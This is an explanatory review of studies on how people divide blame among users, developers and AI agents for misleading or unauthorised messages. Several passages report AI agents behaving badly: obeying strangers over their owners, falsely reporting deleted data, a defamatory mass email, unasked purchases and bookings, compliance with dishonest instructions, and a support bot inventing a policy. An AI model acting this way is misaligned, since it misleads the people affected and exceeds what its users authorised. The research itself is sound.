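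In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer hadn't done enough security testing. Brown had also left the system running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it. The developer got the most blame in this version. The table compares it with the original story and with a fifth experiment, which divided the AI into two parts.

| Who appears in the story when the AI chooses to hack | User | AI | Developer |
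|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not in the story |
| User, AI and careless developer | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| User, language model and agent software | 28.2 | Model 69.9, agent software 79.3 | Not in the story |

Brown's blame fell by 13 points when the story included a developer, even though the new story also gave Brown an extra fault. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer draws responsibility away from the user but not from the AI. The claim about the user is plausible, though the fall was only just significant (p = 0.044) and different participants judged the two stories. The claim about the AI is weaker, because the AI's blame also fell slightly and its fall did not differ significantly from Brown's.

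The developer had done something wrong in both versions, so the experiment can't show how people would judge a careful developer. People might blame the seller of a well-tested email agent much less for the oak promise.

The fifth experiment split the AI into two parts, which is closer to how real agents work. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and separate software with access to the necessary resources carried them out. When the AI chose to hack, participants blamed the software slightly more than the model that had directed it (p = 0.039). They also blamed Brown 21 points less than when the story described a single AI system. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could have blamed the software without blaming Brown less. When Brown ordered the hack himself, splitting the AI made little difference.

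This is a little worrying, because Brown did the same thing in both versions of the story. A company explaining a bad email could make its employee seem less to blame just by describing the software as a chain of components. The experiment doesn't show which firm would gain or lose, because its questions were about the model and the agent software, not the companies behind them.

### Blame for a party that can't pay

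Jurors can't assign blame to an AI, because the law doesn't treat it as a person who can be at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to that blame, with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories in which somebody lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the firm behind it.

In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The server is full, so the system deletes old files without asking, and most of them belong to a neighbour's electronics shop. The neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups. The other stories involve a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan and a leaked novel. Nguyen and colleagues call the AI firm the deployer, but in their stories it also developed the system.

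The jurors first learned a simple test of legal fault, based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI firm and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system couldn't legally bear fault, and divided the 100% among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into money, and divided it again while a calculator on the screen showed the consequences.

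In the first phase, 36% of jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one story. The system received some fault in about 40% of allocations for the leaked novel and 37% for the deleted files, but in only 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. Nguyen and colleagues had written the novel and file stories so that the AI firm contributed to the harm, and the other two so that it didn't. One juror gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the files "without checking with anyone first".

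#### How blame leaks

In the second phase, participants had to reassign the AI's share of the blame to the other parties. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when that share goes to the victim or the user instead of the AI firm. To illustrate how they measure it with an invented case, suppose the oak supplier loses $10,000 and sues both Ana's company, as the user, and the AI firm. A juror first assigns 10% of the fault to the supplier for not phoning before it turned the other buyer away, 30% to Ana's company, 40% to the AI firm and 20% to the agent.

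The absolute calculation assumes that the AI firm should take over all of the agent's 20%, so any of it that ends up with the supplier or Ana's company counts as leakage. The proportional calculation is more lenient and assumes that every other party's share should grow by the same factor. If *a* is the agent's share and *s* is another party's original share, that party's expected new share is 100*s* / (100 − *a*). Here, that is each party's original share divided by 0.8.

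Suppose the juror actually settles on 20% for the supplier and 40% each for Ana's company and the AI firm.

| Allocation without the agent | Supplier | Ana's company | AI firm | Supplier recovers if both can pay | Supplier recovers if Ana's company can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI firm takes the agent's share | 10% | 30% | 60% | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| All shares grow in proportion | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | $8,750 | $5,000 |
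| Juror's choice | 20% | 40% | 40% | $8,000 | $4,000 |

The absolute calculation shows that all 20 points have leaked, 10 to the supplier and 10 to Ana's company. The proportional calculation shows a leak of 10 points, 7.5 to the supplier and 2.5 to the company. The last two columns apply when the supplier's award shrinks with its own share of fault and each defendant pays only for its own share. Leakage to the supplier then directly reduces its award, while leakage to Ana's company hurts the supplier only if the company can't pay.

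Of the 97 real allocations that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The leakage went only to the victim in 23 of these, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage appeared in 26 (27%) of the 95 allocations for which it could be calculated.

The 73% figure depends on the view that an AI firm should answer for its system much as an employer answers for an employee. Some jurors shared this view, and one wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". A juror who scales up everyone's share hasn't obviously singled out the victim or the user, so the 27% figure is better evidence that people shift blame onto victims and users. Even the 27% may include jurors who just changed their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

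#### Jurors and liability thresholds

Under some American rules, compensation changes abruptly at a particular percentage of fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested four of these rules in the third phase. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the invented juror's choice above, assuming Ana's company can't pay.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the supplier could recover |
|---|---|---|
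| Contributory negligence | Any fault by the victim bars compensation | $0 |
| Modified comparative negligence | Fault of 50% or more by the victim bars compensation | $4,000, because the supplier has only 20% |
| Joint and several liability | Any fault by a defendant can make it pay the whole award | $8,000 from the AI firm |
| Modified joint and several liability | Fault of 51% or more by a defendant can make it pay the whole award | $4,000, because the AI firm has only 40% |

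Leakage can cost a victim much more under such rules. Under the last rule, the supplier could have collected $9,000 from the AI firm if the agent's share had gone to the firm, bringing it to 60%. By assigning that share to the agent, the juror keeps the firm below the threshold and leaves the supplier with $4,000.

Jurors who knew the rule rarely adjusted their percentages to get the result they wanted. After learning about a threshold, jurors moved across it in 10 of 258 allocations, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't heard of it. None of the four rules had a significant effect on its own. Together, they raised the share of allocations on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

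The few jurors who crossed the threshold didn't mention the money. One reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the AI firm's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that the firm had led the user to believe the data would be safe, which nothing in the story supported.

Nguyen and colleagues argue from these results that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, since jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to reach a rich defendant. The evidence is fairly good for that rule, because most jurors in the relevant stories initially gave the AI firm no fault and very few changed their minds. The evidence is much weaker for contributory negligence, because few jurors' initial allocations were close enough to the threshold to tempt them to cross it. Joint liability also wouldn't help a supplier if the agent's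 blame shifted only to that supplier.

### Does it matter whether the AI seems to have a mind?

An agent that signs its emails with a name and chats about the weather may seem more like a person than one that sends order forms. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether seeing an AI as more like a person affects how people assign blame. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and divided up the responsibility. On average, they assigned 40.5% to the programmer, 34.8% to the company, 16.9% to the government and 7.8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned it more responsibility and the company less.

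Joo then ran two experiments in which some participants read about an AI with a personality. In one experiment, the AI was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a personality raised its rating from 2.36 to 3.03, while the company's rating didn't fall and if anything rose slightly.

In the other experiment, 101 participants again divided 100%. This time the personality raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. Joo sees this as a sign that companies could use a humanlike AI as a scapegoat. But the p-values (0.04 and 0.045) come from one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. Neither change would have been significant in the more usual two-tailed test.

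Other studies suggest that an AI doesn't need a mind for people to hold it responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver at a junction with poor visibility. An AI assistant that only gave warnings was either on or off, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the AI were each responsible, from −100 to 100.

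Participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash, and the assistant 47 points more responsible, if the assistant had been on. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or just made the steering wheel vibrate. Participants held the assistant responsible even though they described it as a tool.

In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the assistant with a warning device that had no AI. Participants rated the device 14 points less responsible for the crash when it was on than when it was off. The researchers conclude that people share responsibility with a tool only if it contains AI. The device's ratings support this more clearly than the driver's, which were still 17 points lower when the device was on.

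The AI assistant also received much more credit for avoiding a crash than blame for failing to prevent one, a difference of 86 points. Earp and colleagues found that people often lose credit for good work if they used AI, and perhaps some of that credit goes to the AI. If so, Ana's agent would get much of the praise for a bargain on oak, and Ana might not escape much of the blame when it makes a bad promise.

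Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming an AI and seeing AI systems as having minds (correlations of 0.11 and 0.12). But they asked about the AI systems that jurors use in daily life, while Joo asked about the AI in the story. Someone could think her own chatbot has no mind and still blame a fictional AI that seems to have one.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers compare the AI with different people. In the original bank story, participants blame the AI more than its user, while in the bombing and fertilizer stories they blame it less than a human who does the same thing. Carro and Lagnado's role swap shows that both can be true. The supplier could easily blame the agent more than Ana for the unprompted email, but less than they would blame a human assistant for sending the same one.

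Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which automated drivers got less blame than human drivers when both had made mistakes, and another in which they got more blame across all the situations tested.

The stories also differ in what the AI does. The system in the bank story weighs its options and chooses to commit a crime, while the photo app applies a bad label. Differences like this probably explain much of the gap between the AI's rating of 73.7 out of 100 in the bank story and the 7.8% average for AI systems across the five stories in Joo's first study. The response scale can't explain all of it, because Joo's participants still gave the AI a low rating when they could rate each party freely. Timing may also matter, because Joo collected her answers in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when blaming software may have seemed stranger.

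The choice of scale matters most when testing whether blaming the AI reduces the blame on anyone else. In Joo's studies, it reduced the company's blame only when the shares had to add up to 100%. Hohenstein and Jung's experiment on smart replies had the same constraint. Separate scales remove it, and Brown still received less blame on them when Carro and Lagnado split the AI into two parts, so people sometimes trade off blame even when the scale doesn't require it.

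Each kind of scale has a drawback. With separate scales, the user, the AI and the developer in the bank story together receive 187 out of a possible 300 points, and no court could use these ratings to divide damages. But a supplier can be furious with Ana, her company and the developer all at once, and a fixed total would hide this.

### Vague instructions as cover

If people blame a user less for a vague instruction, users have a reason to be vague. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, on how people use this opportunity. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying.

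About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, but only 12% to 16% were when they just had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Choosing profit let them benefit from lies without telling the machine to lie.

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. So an AI agent might follow a manager's instruction to make a false promise when a human assistant would refuse.

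These results fit the bank experiment well. Brown received 37 points less blame when he asked only for money, and people seem readier to cheat when they can make that kind of request. But the participants weren't hiding from an angry victim, so they may have wanted to protect their consciences more than their reputations. They also cheated for small sums in an anonymous task. A buyer who tells her agent to secure timber by any means has to face customers and colleagues afterwards, which might restrain her or make the excuse more attractive.

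### Judging without the facts

Participants in nearly all of these experiments knew exactly what had happened. Carro and Lagnado's story, for example, begins with the findings of an investigation and quotes Brown's request. The supplier, however, has an email with Ana's name at the bottom and can't see what she asked for. Brown's blame depended heavily on the wording of his instruction, so the supplier lacks the fact most relevant to judging Ana. It may assume that she meant every word and blame her accordingly. None of these studies compared people who knew what the user had asked for with people who had to guess.

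The harms in these experiments also differ from those of a misleading message. The nearest case is the fake kidnapping in Nguyen and colleagues' study. A fan makes recordings of an influencer's voice crying for help, one with an AI tool and the rest with ordinary software. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who sends $100,000. The jurors learned that there was no evidence that the AI recording was the one used, which gave them little reason to blame the AI or the firm behind it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how people would divide blame if an agent wrote and sent a false promise itself. Jurors might also be harder on somebody who believed a false message than on a shopkeeper who lost his files, because the recipient could have called to check.

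The participants came from online survey sites, and most lived in the US or other rich democracies. Nguyen and colleagues included only people with a university degree. Their participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors have to persuade one another.

They also had nothing at stake, unlike everyone involved in the oak order. Joo cites a study by Dong and Bocian in which people attributed responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. If that holds for email, Ana and the supplier could both be sincere when she blames the agent for the promise and the supplier blames her.

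## Field studies of agents in shared conversations

People who share a conversation with an agent usually see its messages but not the instructions behind them. In 2026, researchers studied such conversations in friends' group chats, in a laboratory's email and chat accounts, and on a social network for agents. One well-documented case can show that a confusion happens and how it comes about, but not how often it happens, because the researchers didn't count the messages that caused no confusion.

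### A personal agent among friends

In February 2026, the engineer Leonardo Borges built a personal agent called Liv and introduced it to his friends' group chats. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) reports on two months of live use. Liv ran on Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging accounts, memory and tools. It had its own profile picture, a sense of humour modelled on Borges's, and access to his calendar, email and credit card.

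Liv took part in nine groups, seven on WhatsApp and two on Signal, with about 15 to 20 people in all. Borges analysed about 16,000 messages from six of the groups and his private chat with Liv. Twelve group members filled in a written form with open-ended questions, which the paper calls a structured interview.

At first, Liv's messages came from Borges's own account, marked with a prefix. After a few days he bought Liv a phone number, so everyone could see which messages came from the agent. But Borges and Gill report that the group still couldn't tell whether Liv was acting on a request, a standing instruction or its own initiative, which is the problem of delegation legibility.

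With an invented restaurant booking, the group would see the same message in each case, but Borges would have to explain something different.

| Why Liv books the restaurant | What Borges decided | What an unhappy friend could ask him |
|---|---|---|
| He asked for that restaurant | The restaurant | Why he picked it |
| He once told Liv to arrange a monthly lunch | That there should be lunches | Why he left the choice to Liv |
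| Liv came up with the lunch itself | Only what Liv had access to | Why Liv could book anything unasked |

Responsibility for the real bookings was harder to assign. Borges told one group that Liv had organised lunches "completely independently". Liv had used his credit card and email account to coordinate the venues, make the reservations and confirm who was coming. Liv replied that he had given it the card and Gmail access, and "the rest was natural consequence".

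Borges and Gill say this reply overstated the autonomy Borges had granted. If so, his own announcement probably did too. His friends had heard from both him and Liv but still didn't know whether he had asked for the lunches.

In another group, Borges told Liv to "figure this one out with the crew" and let him know once it was sorted. Liv settled on a venue and booked it without his review. This time the request was clear, but it specified only the result, much like Ana's instruction to keep the oak deliveries on schedule. A friend who hated the venue couldn't tell whether it reflected Borges's taste or Liv's own choice.

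Borges and Gill warn that this gives users a new excuse: "Oh, that was Liv, not me". They wrote the line as an illustration and don't report anyone using it. But the excuse would be hard to disprove, since Borges alone knew what he had asked for and held the logs.

Liv could also say things Borges would rather have kept private. When a friend proposed a Friday lunch, Liv told the group that Borges's day looked open apart from a family call at 11pm. Borges hadn't authorised it to share this, and he would have felt awkward claiming afterwards that he was busy.

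One friend tried to get Liv to commit Borges to paying expensive restaurant bills. Another posed as Borges to authorise actions in his name, but failed because Liv checked the message's metadata against the claimed identity. If the impersonation had worked, the group would have seen another ordinary message from Liv.

The evidence that friends couldn't tell these cases apart is limited because it comes from how the messages looked. Nobody showed group members a set of Liv's messages and asked them to guess the instruction behind each one. Borges could have run that test, because he knew what he had requested. His friends might have guessed fairly well, since they knew his habits.

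Borges also built the agent, was the main subject, coded the data alone and now sells Liv4All, a subscription product based on Liv. He chose excerpts to illustrate or complicate his ideas rather than to measure how common anything was. All the respondents were his friends, and people who left the groups or refused to be in one with Liv aren't represented. Borges and Gill disclose all of this. The commercial interest is most worrying for their claims about how attached people became to Liv, because attachment helps to sell agents. It is less worrying for their claims about delegation legibility, because unclear responsibility is unlikely to help sell them.

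These groups were also an easy case in that everyone knew Borges and could ask him about the lunch, whereas the timber supplier may never have met Ana.

### Agents that took orders from strangers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents of Chaos* that an agent's instructions can come from someone other than the user, a case that Borges and Gill's three possibilities leave out. They gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, access to the chat platform Discord and wide control over the machines they ran on. Each agent had an "owner", the paper's term for the user. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary correspondents and sometimes trying to make them fail.

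The agents rarely acted on their own initiative, even though scheduled check-ins allowed them to. Faulty scheduling software may have been part of the reason, but the researchers saw no more initiative after fixing their setup. Most of the agents' actions began with a human request, often from someone other than the owner. They carried out most requests from people with no authority over them, unless the request looked plainly harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

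#### False reports of finished work

The agents also reported work as done when it wasn't. In one case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With her approval, it eventually reset its own mail setup, which cut it off from its mailbox, and reported that the password was gone. Its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

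The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash published an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with the theme "nuclear options work". Another agent then put Ash on a public list of offenders for deleting the password without authorisation. The accusation was wrong, because the researcher had asked for the deletion and Ash had never actually deleted the password.

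Ash made false statements about its own conduct too. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept responding. It also said it would reply only by email, while posting the reply in a public channel.

Shapira and colleagues point out that such reports create a false record, which people and other agents may then rely on. Suppose Ana discovers the oak order in time and tells her agent to cancel it. The agent reports that it has done so, and she tells the supplier that the order is cancelled. If no cancellation went out, Ana has herself made a false statement in good faith.

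#### A defamatory message to everyone

The most serious message came after the two weeks had ended. Ash wrongly accepted a researcher as its owner and, at her request, sent all its email contacts and others an urgent warning that accused a man of planning violence. It also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. The man's name, Haman Harasha, is that of the villain in the biblical Book of Esther, so the message presumably defamed no real person.

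Within minutes, several recipients contacted the researcher to ask about the message. They were taking part in the same project, which is probably why they knew whom to ask. A stranger would have seen only that the warning came from Ash. Anyone who traced Ash to its owner would have reached a man who hadn't asked for the message, though he had helped give Ash the means to send it.

#### Owner, requester or deployer

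Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility in such cases should lie with the owner, the person who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent. For the reset mailbox, they also consider the developers of the agent software and the provider of the model. They leave the question open, but suggest that for some of these outcomes, no single person can reasonably claim responsibility.

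That may be true of the mailbox. The researcher asked for a deletion and approved the reset, the owner had allowed the agent to do such things, and neither wanted to lose the mail account. It is much less convincing for the defamatory message. If the target had been real, most of the blame would have belonged to the person who made up the accusation and asked Ash to spread it, though the recipients would have had trouble finding her.

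The study can't show how often agents fail in these ways. The researchers were looking for failures, and getting an agent to fail once, even after several unsuccessful attempts, was enough to make a case. They describe five cases in which agents resisted, including one where an agent refused to forge an email's sender address, but they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Incident records, which collect failures from ordinary use, also lack a count of the times nothing went wrong.

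The agents ran on models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Shapira and colleagues expect engineering to fix some of the failures. They are less hopeful about failures involving authority, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's messages as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably identify who is entitled to give orders.

### Users who know the settings

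Users may not be able to say clearly which decisions were theirs, even when they configured the agent themselves. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied "agentic companions", AI friends or partners that remember past conversations, wake up on a schedule and send messages unprompted. They interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, and read the code of twelve open-source projects without running it. The projects included four companion systems and four assistants built on similar mechanisms.

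In many of these projects, ordinary code determines when the model can act, and the model decides what to do. For example, a companion called pulse has a timer that wakes the model and lets it choose whether to explore, create something, contact the user or rest.

The systems differ in what can stop a message. The assistant Sentient uses code to hold notifications during quiet hours. GAIA, another assistant, instructs the model to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, the model has to output a specific marker to stay silent, and any other output goes to the user's phone.

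An unwanted message would therefore have a different explanation in each system. In Sentient, the developer's checks would not have covered the situation. In GAIA, the model would have failed to follow its instructions. In dylan-heartbeat, the software might be working as designed. The recipient would see the same message in each case and might blame the model for a developer's choice.

The interviewees knew much more than an ordinary recipient, but this didn't make their agents seem less autonomous. One of them, P10, had mentioned her regret about a school she never attended. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked. She said the wake-up was programmed, but the search was "something he decided at that moment".

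Her distinction is a reasonable description, since she had set the timer but hadn't chosen the topic. It becomes a problem if "he decided" also means that she isn't accountable for anything. She had chosen to let software act on open-ended prompts, as Ana's company had when it turned off approvals.

P10 also connected her companion to email to let it write to pen pals, partly so that she wouldn't have to read the letters, which she regarded as part of its private life. The companion used the tool only a few times, and it's unclear from the interview whether she ever read the letters. But as Feng, Xiao and Shen note, they went to real people through a channel she had set up. If one had upset a pen pal, P10 might have been unable to explain it, and her ignorance would have been deliberate, even if her reasons were kind.

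Other participants stepped in when their interests were at stake. P9 asked for changes when her agent revealed her occupation in a forum post. P1 restricted her agent to read-only access after it modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. These participants could treat an agent as an independent partner and still take away its permissions.

The interviews offer some support for Hong and colleagues' untested idea that people feel less answerable for a text when they see the AI as an intentional contributor. They don't test the idea, because they covered how autonomous the companions seemed, not whether the women would accept responsibility for what their companions told others. Feng, Xiao and Shen also recruited people in sustained relationships with their agents, nine of them romantic. Someone who uses an agent to order timber would probably find it easier to see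 the agent as software.

### When an AI speaks for someone in a group

A user can also worry about being held to an agent's words. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found this in a laboratory experiment with 96 people in Korea, reported in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They formed 24 chat groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", gave the junior a different preference from the seniors, and asked the groups to make decisions such as whom to promote.

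In some discussions, the junior could privately send an objection to an AI agent, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The agent also posted objections it had generated itself, so the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. Only the junior knew that this channel existed. Lee and colleagues made the source unclear to protect people who might be afraid to disagree.

Juniors felt less psychologically safe with the private channel, giving an average rating of 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI and 4.08 when the agent posted only its own objections. Many felt that the group had dismissed their views. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors could shrug this off more easily when the agent hadn't been making their own argument.

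In interviews, several juniors were uncomfortable with how the agent reformulated their ideas. One said it had expressed their point too formally. Another participant, P12, asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision: "is that my responsibility or its responsibility?"

A user like Borges could say "that was Liv, not me" to disown a message he had asked for. P12 had the reverse worry, that a junior might have to answer for an argument the agent had reshaped. Under Ludwig's account of spokespeople, the junior would normally be committed to the gist and not the exact wording. But the account also requires that the audience know about the arrangement, and the seniors didn't.

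These were short discussions between people playing assigned roles, and only about a dozen juniors used the private channel. Most groups followed the seniors' preference anyway, so P12's question was mostly hypothetical. A real employee would have more reason to ask it if their relayed objection lost the company a contract.

### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

Readers attributed posts on Moltbook to AI agents when people may have been behind them. The site opened in January 2026 as a forum for agents. Within days, news reports cited its posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and hostility towards humanity as evidence of what AI agents do when left to themselves.

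Early evidence left it unclear whether a person or an agent had produced a given post on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

Li tried to detect human involvement in Moltbook posts from their timing. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, so Li reasoned that human involvement should make the intervals between posts less regular. He measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of 0, while one that posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13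 hours has the same average interval but a coefficient above 1.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of 9,838 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li also traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. He concludes that people were behind most of the dramatic content.

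The 15.3% figure could easily be too low. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, but the agent may decide not to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, independently of its earlier choices, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). The agent would then need to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to have a coefficient below 0.5. An agent acting without any human involvement that posted on a quarter of its wake-ups would have a coefficient of 0.87 and be classified as unclear.

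This can't explain scores above 1, but a long interruption can. For example, twenty intervals of four hours and one of 44 hours give a score of about 1.4. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study, so the results depend on how the calculation treats that gap.

Li uses the shutdown to check the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were ones that posted irregularly, a much higher share than on the site overall. This is good evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but an attentive owner may still let the agent choose its own topics and words.

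Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and had to leave out the 82% of authors who had posted fewer than five times. Other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, showed no relation to timing. Li treats them as separate kinds of influence, but the lack of a relation also means that they don't corroborate the classification. The study gives good reason to doubt that agents came up with the viral themes unaided, but it is weaker evidence that people wrote the posts.

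Ash's post about the password shows the difficulty. Ash's owner set the timing by asking for a summary and a post, but Ash wrote the text and chose how to present the story. If an owner made many such requests at odd hours, the agent would look human-influenced by Li's test, even if it wrote every word.

An agent can also post on a regular schedule while repeating views its owner gave it, so the schedule is little evidence of where its ideas come from. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some perhaps in detail and others leaving it plenty of room. This may explain why *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) describes most Moltbook agents as operating autonomously on schedules, while Li finds human influence in most of those he could classify.

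Other researchers who collected Moltbook data didn't try to separate autonomous activity from human involvement. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) states that its data can't show whether an agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) adds that some posts may come from humans imitating agents, and that one person may control several accounts.

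In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents and surveyed 53. All 11 interviewees had given their agents guidance or source material, in varying amounts, and some revised it when the posts became repetitive. The researchers looked for owners they could identify and favoured agents with unusually original posts, so their sample can't show what share of Moltbook was human work. But it suggests that asking whether a post came from a person or an agent is often too simple. An agent might have chosen the words, using material its owner provided, on a schedule its owner set.

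## Incident records of misleading or unauthorised messages

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses incident records to classify how people's dealings with agents go wrong. The records come from two public repositories, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which summarise reported cases and link to the news coverage.

### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

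On 17 June 2026, the two repositories together held 3,754 records. Wang and colleagues searched them for 98 products that they counted as agents, for the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates. They checked each one against its sources and dropped 255, leaving 695 incidents. Of the dropped records, 135 didn't involve a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that arose outside the agent's interactions with people, such as in a dispute over training data.

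The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that rate holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omission affects the counts more than the categories.

Wang and colleagues also define "agent" broadly. Their data include ChatGPT, Amazon's Alexa and companion chatbots, so the figure of 695 covers more than failures of software like Ana's email agent.

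To build the categories, two of the researchers described 200 incidents in their own words, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. The final list has 12 "failure modes", and one incident can involve several. Both researchers then independently coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.93 for the modes and 0.95 for autonomy (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

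They coded autonomy as low in 453 incidents, where the user was involved in each thing the agent contributed, and as high in the other 242, where the agent led the work and the user only delegated, approved or observed. This division is coarse because the high group includes both users who approve a plan beforehand and users who just read a summary afterwards, though only the former could have stopped anything. The coding therefore can't isolate whether a user read a message before it went out, as Ana might have done with the email, which mattered most in the oak case.

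These counts cover only published reports, so they do not show how often failures happen. Published reports probably over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories in English, and they rarely include failures that a company caught internally. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also from recent years, so comparing low and high autonomy partly means comparing older and newer systems.

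### How three kinds of failure change with autonomy

Three of the modes bear most directly on misleading or unauthorised messages.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 | 224 |
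| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |

When a chatbot has low autonomy, an unclear role usually means that it makes false claims about itself to the person it is talking to. For example, chatbots on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers. When an agent has high autonomy, its audience is often wider, and people may also be wrong about whose authority it has. A GPT-3 bot answered questions on Reddit for about a week, and readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them. People skimming a thread have much less reason to ask whether the writer is human than people choosing a therapist.

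When an AI system has little autonomy, unclear provenance typically involves a single text with a false source. ChatGPT invented entire *Guardian* articles, complete with bylines, but a suspicious reader could search for them. More autonomous agents gather and rework material over several unmonitored steps, and the result can look as if a person has vouched for it. Amazon created product listings for independent retailers from their websites without the retailers' knowledge, and some had AI-generated pictures or the wrong prices. The listings looked ordinary, so shoppers had no reason to suspect that the retailers had never seen them. The timber supplier is in a similar position, because a signed order implies that a buyer decided to place it.

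When an AI system has little autonomy, its boundary violations mostly stay within one output. A student asked Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. That was offensive, but she didn't have to use the picture. An agent with more autonomy may act on the world before the user sees anything. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Ana's unprompted email is the same kind of failure, with more serious consequences.

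Boundary violations appear in about 38% of incidents at both levels of autonomy. Autonomy may still affect overreach, since the figure depends on which incidents reporters chose to cover. The figure also ignores differences in severity, so an unwanted purchase counts the same as unwanted blue eyes.

### "Sam" at Cursor

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a programming tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. One asked customer support why and got an email from "Sam". As eWeek quotes it, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. According to Fortune, there was no such policy and no human behind the email. The customer didn't know that Sam was a bot, and other users who read about the reply on Reddit took it as official. Some announced they were cancelling their subscriptions.

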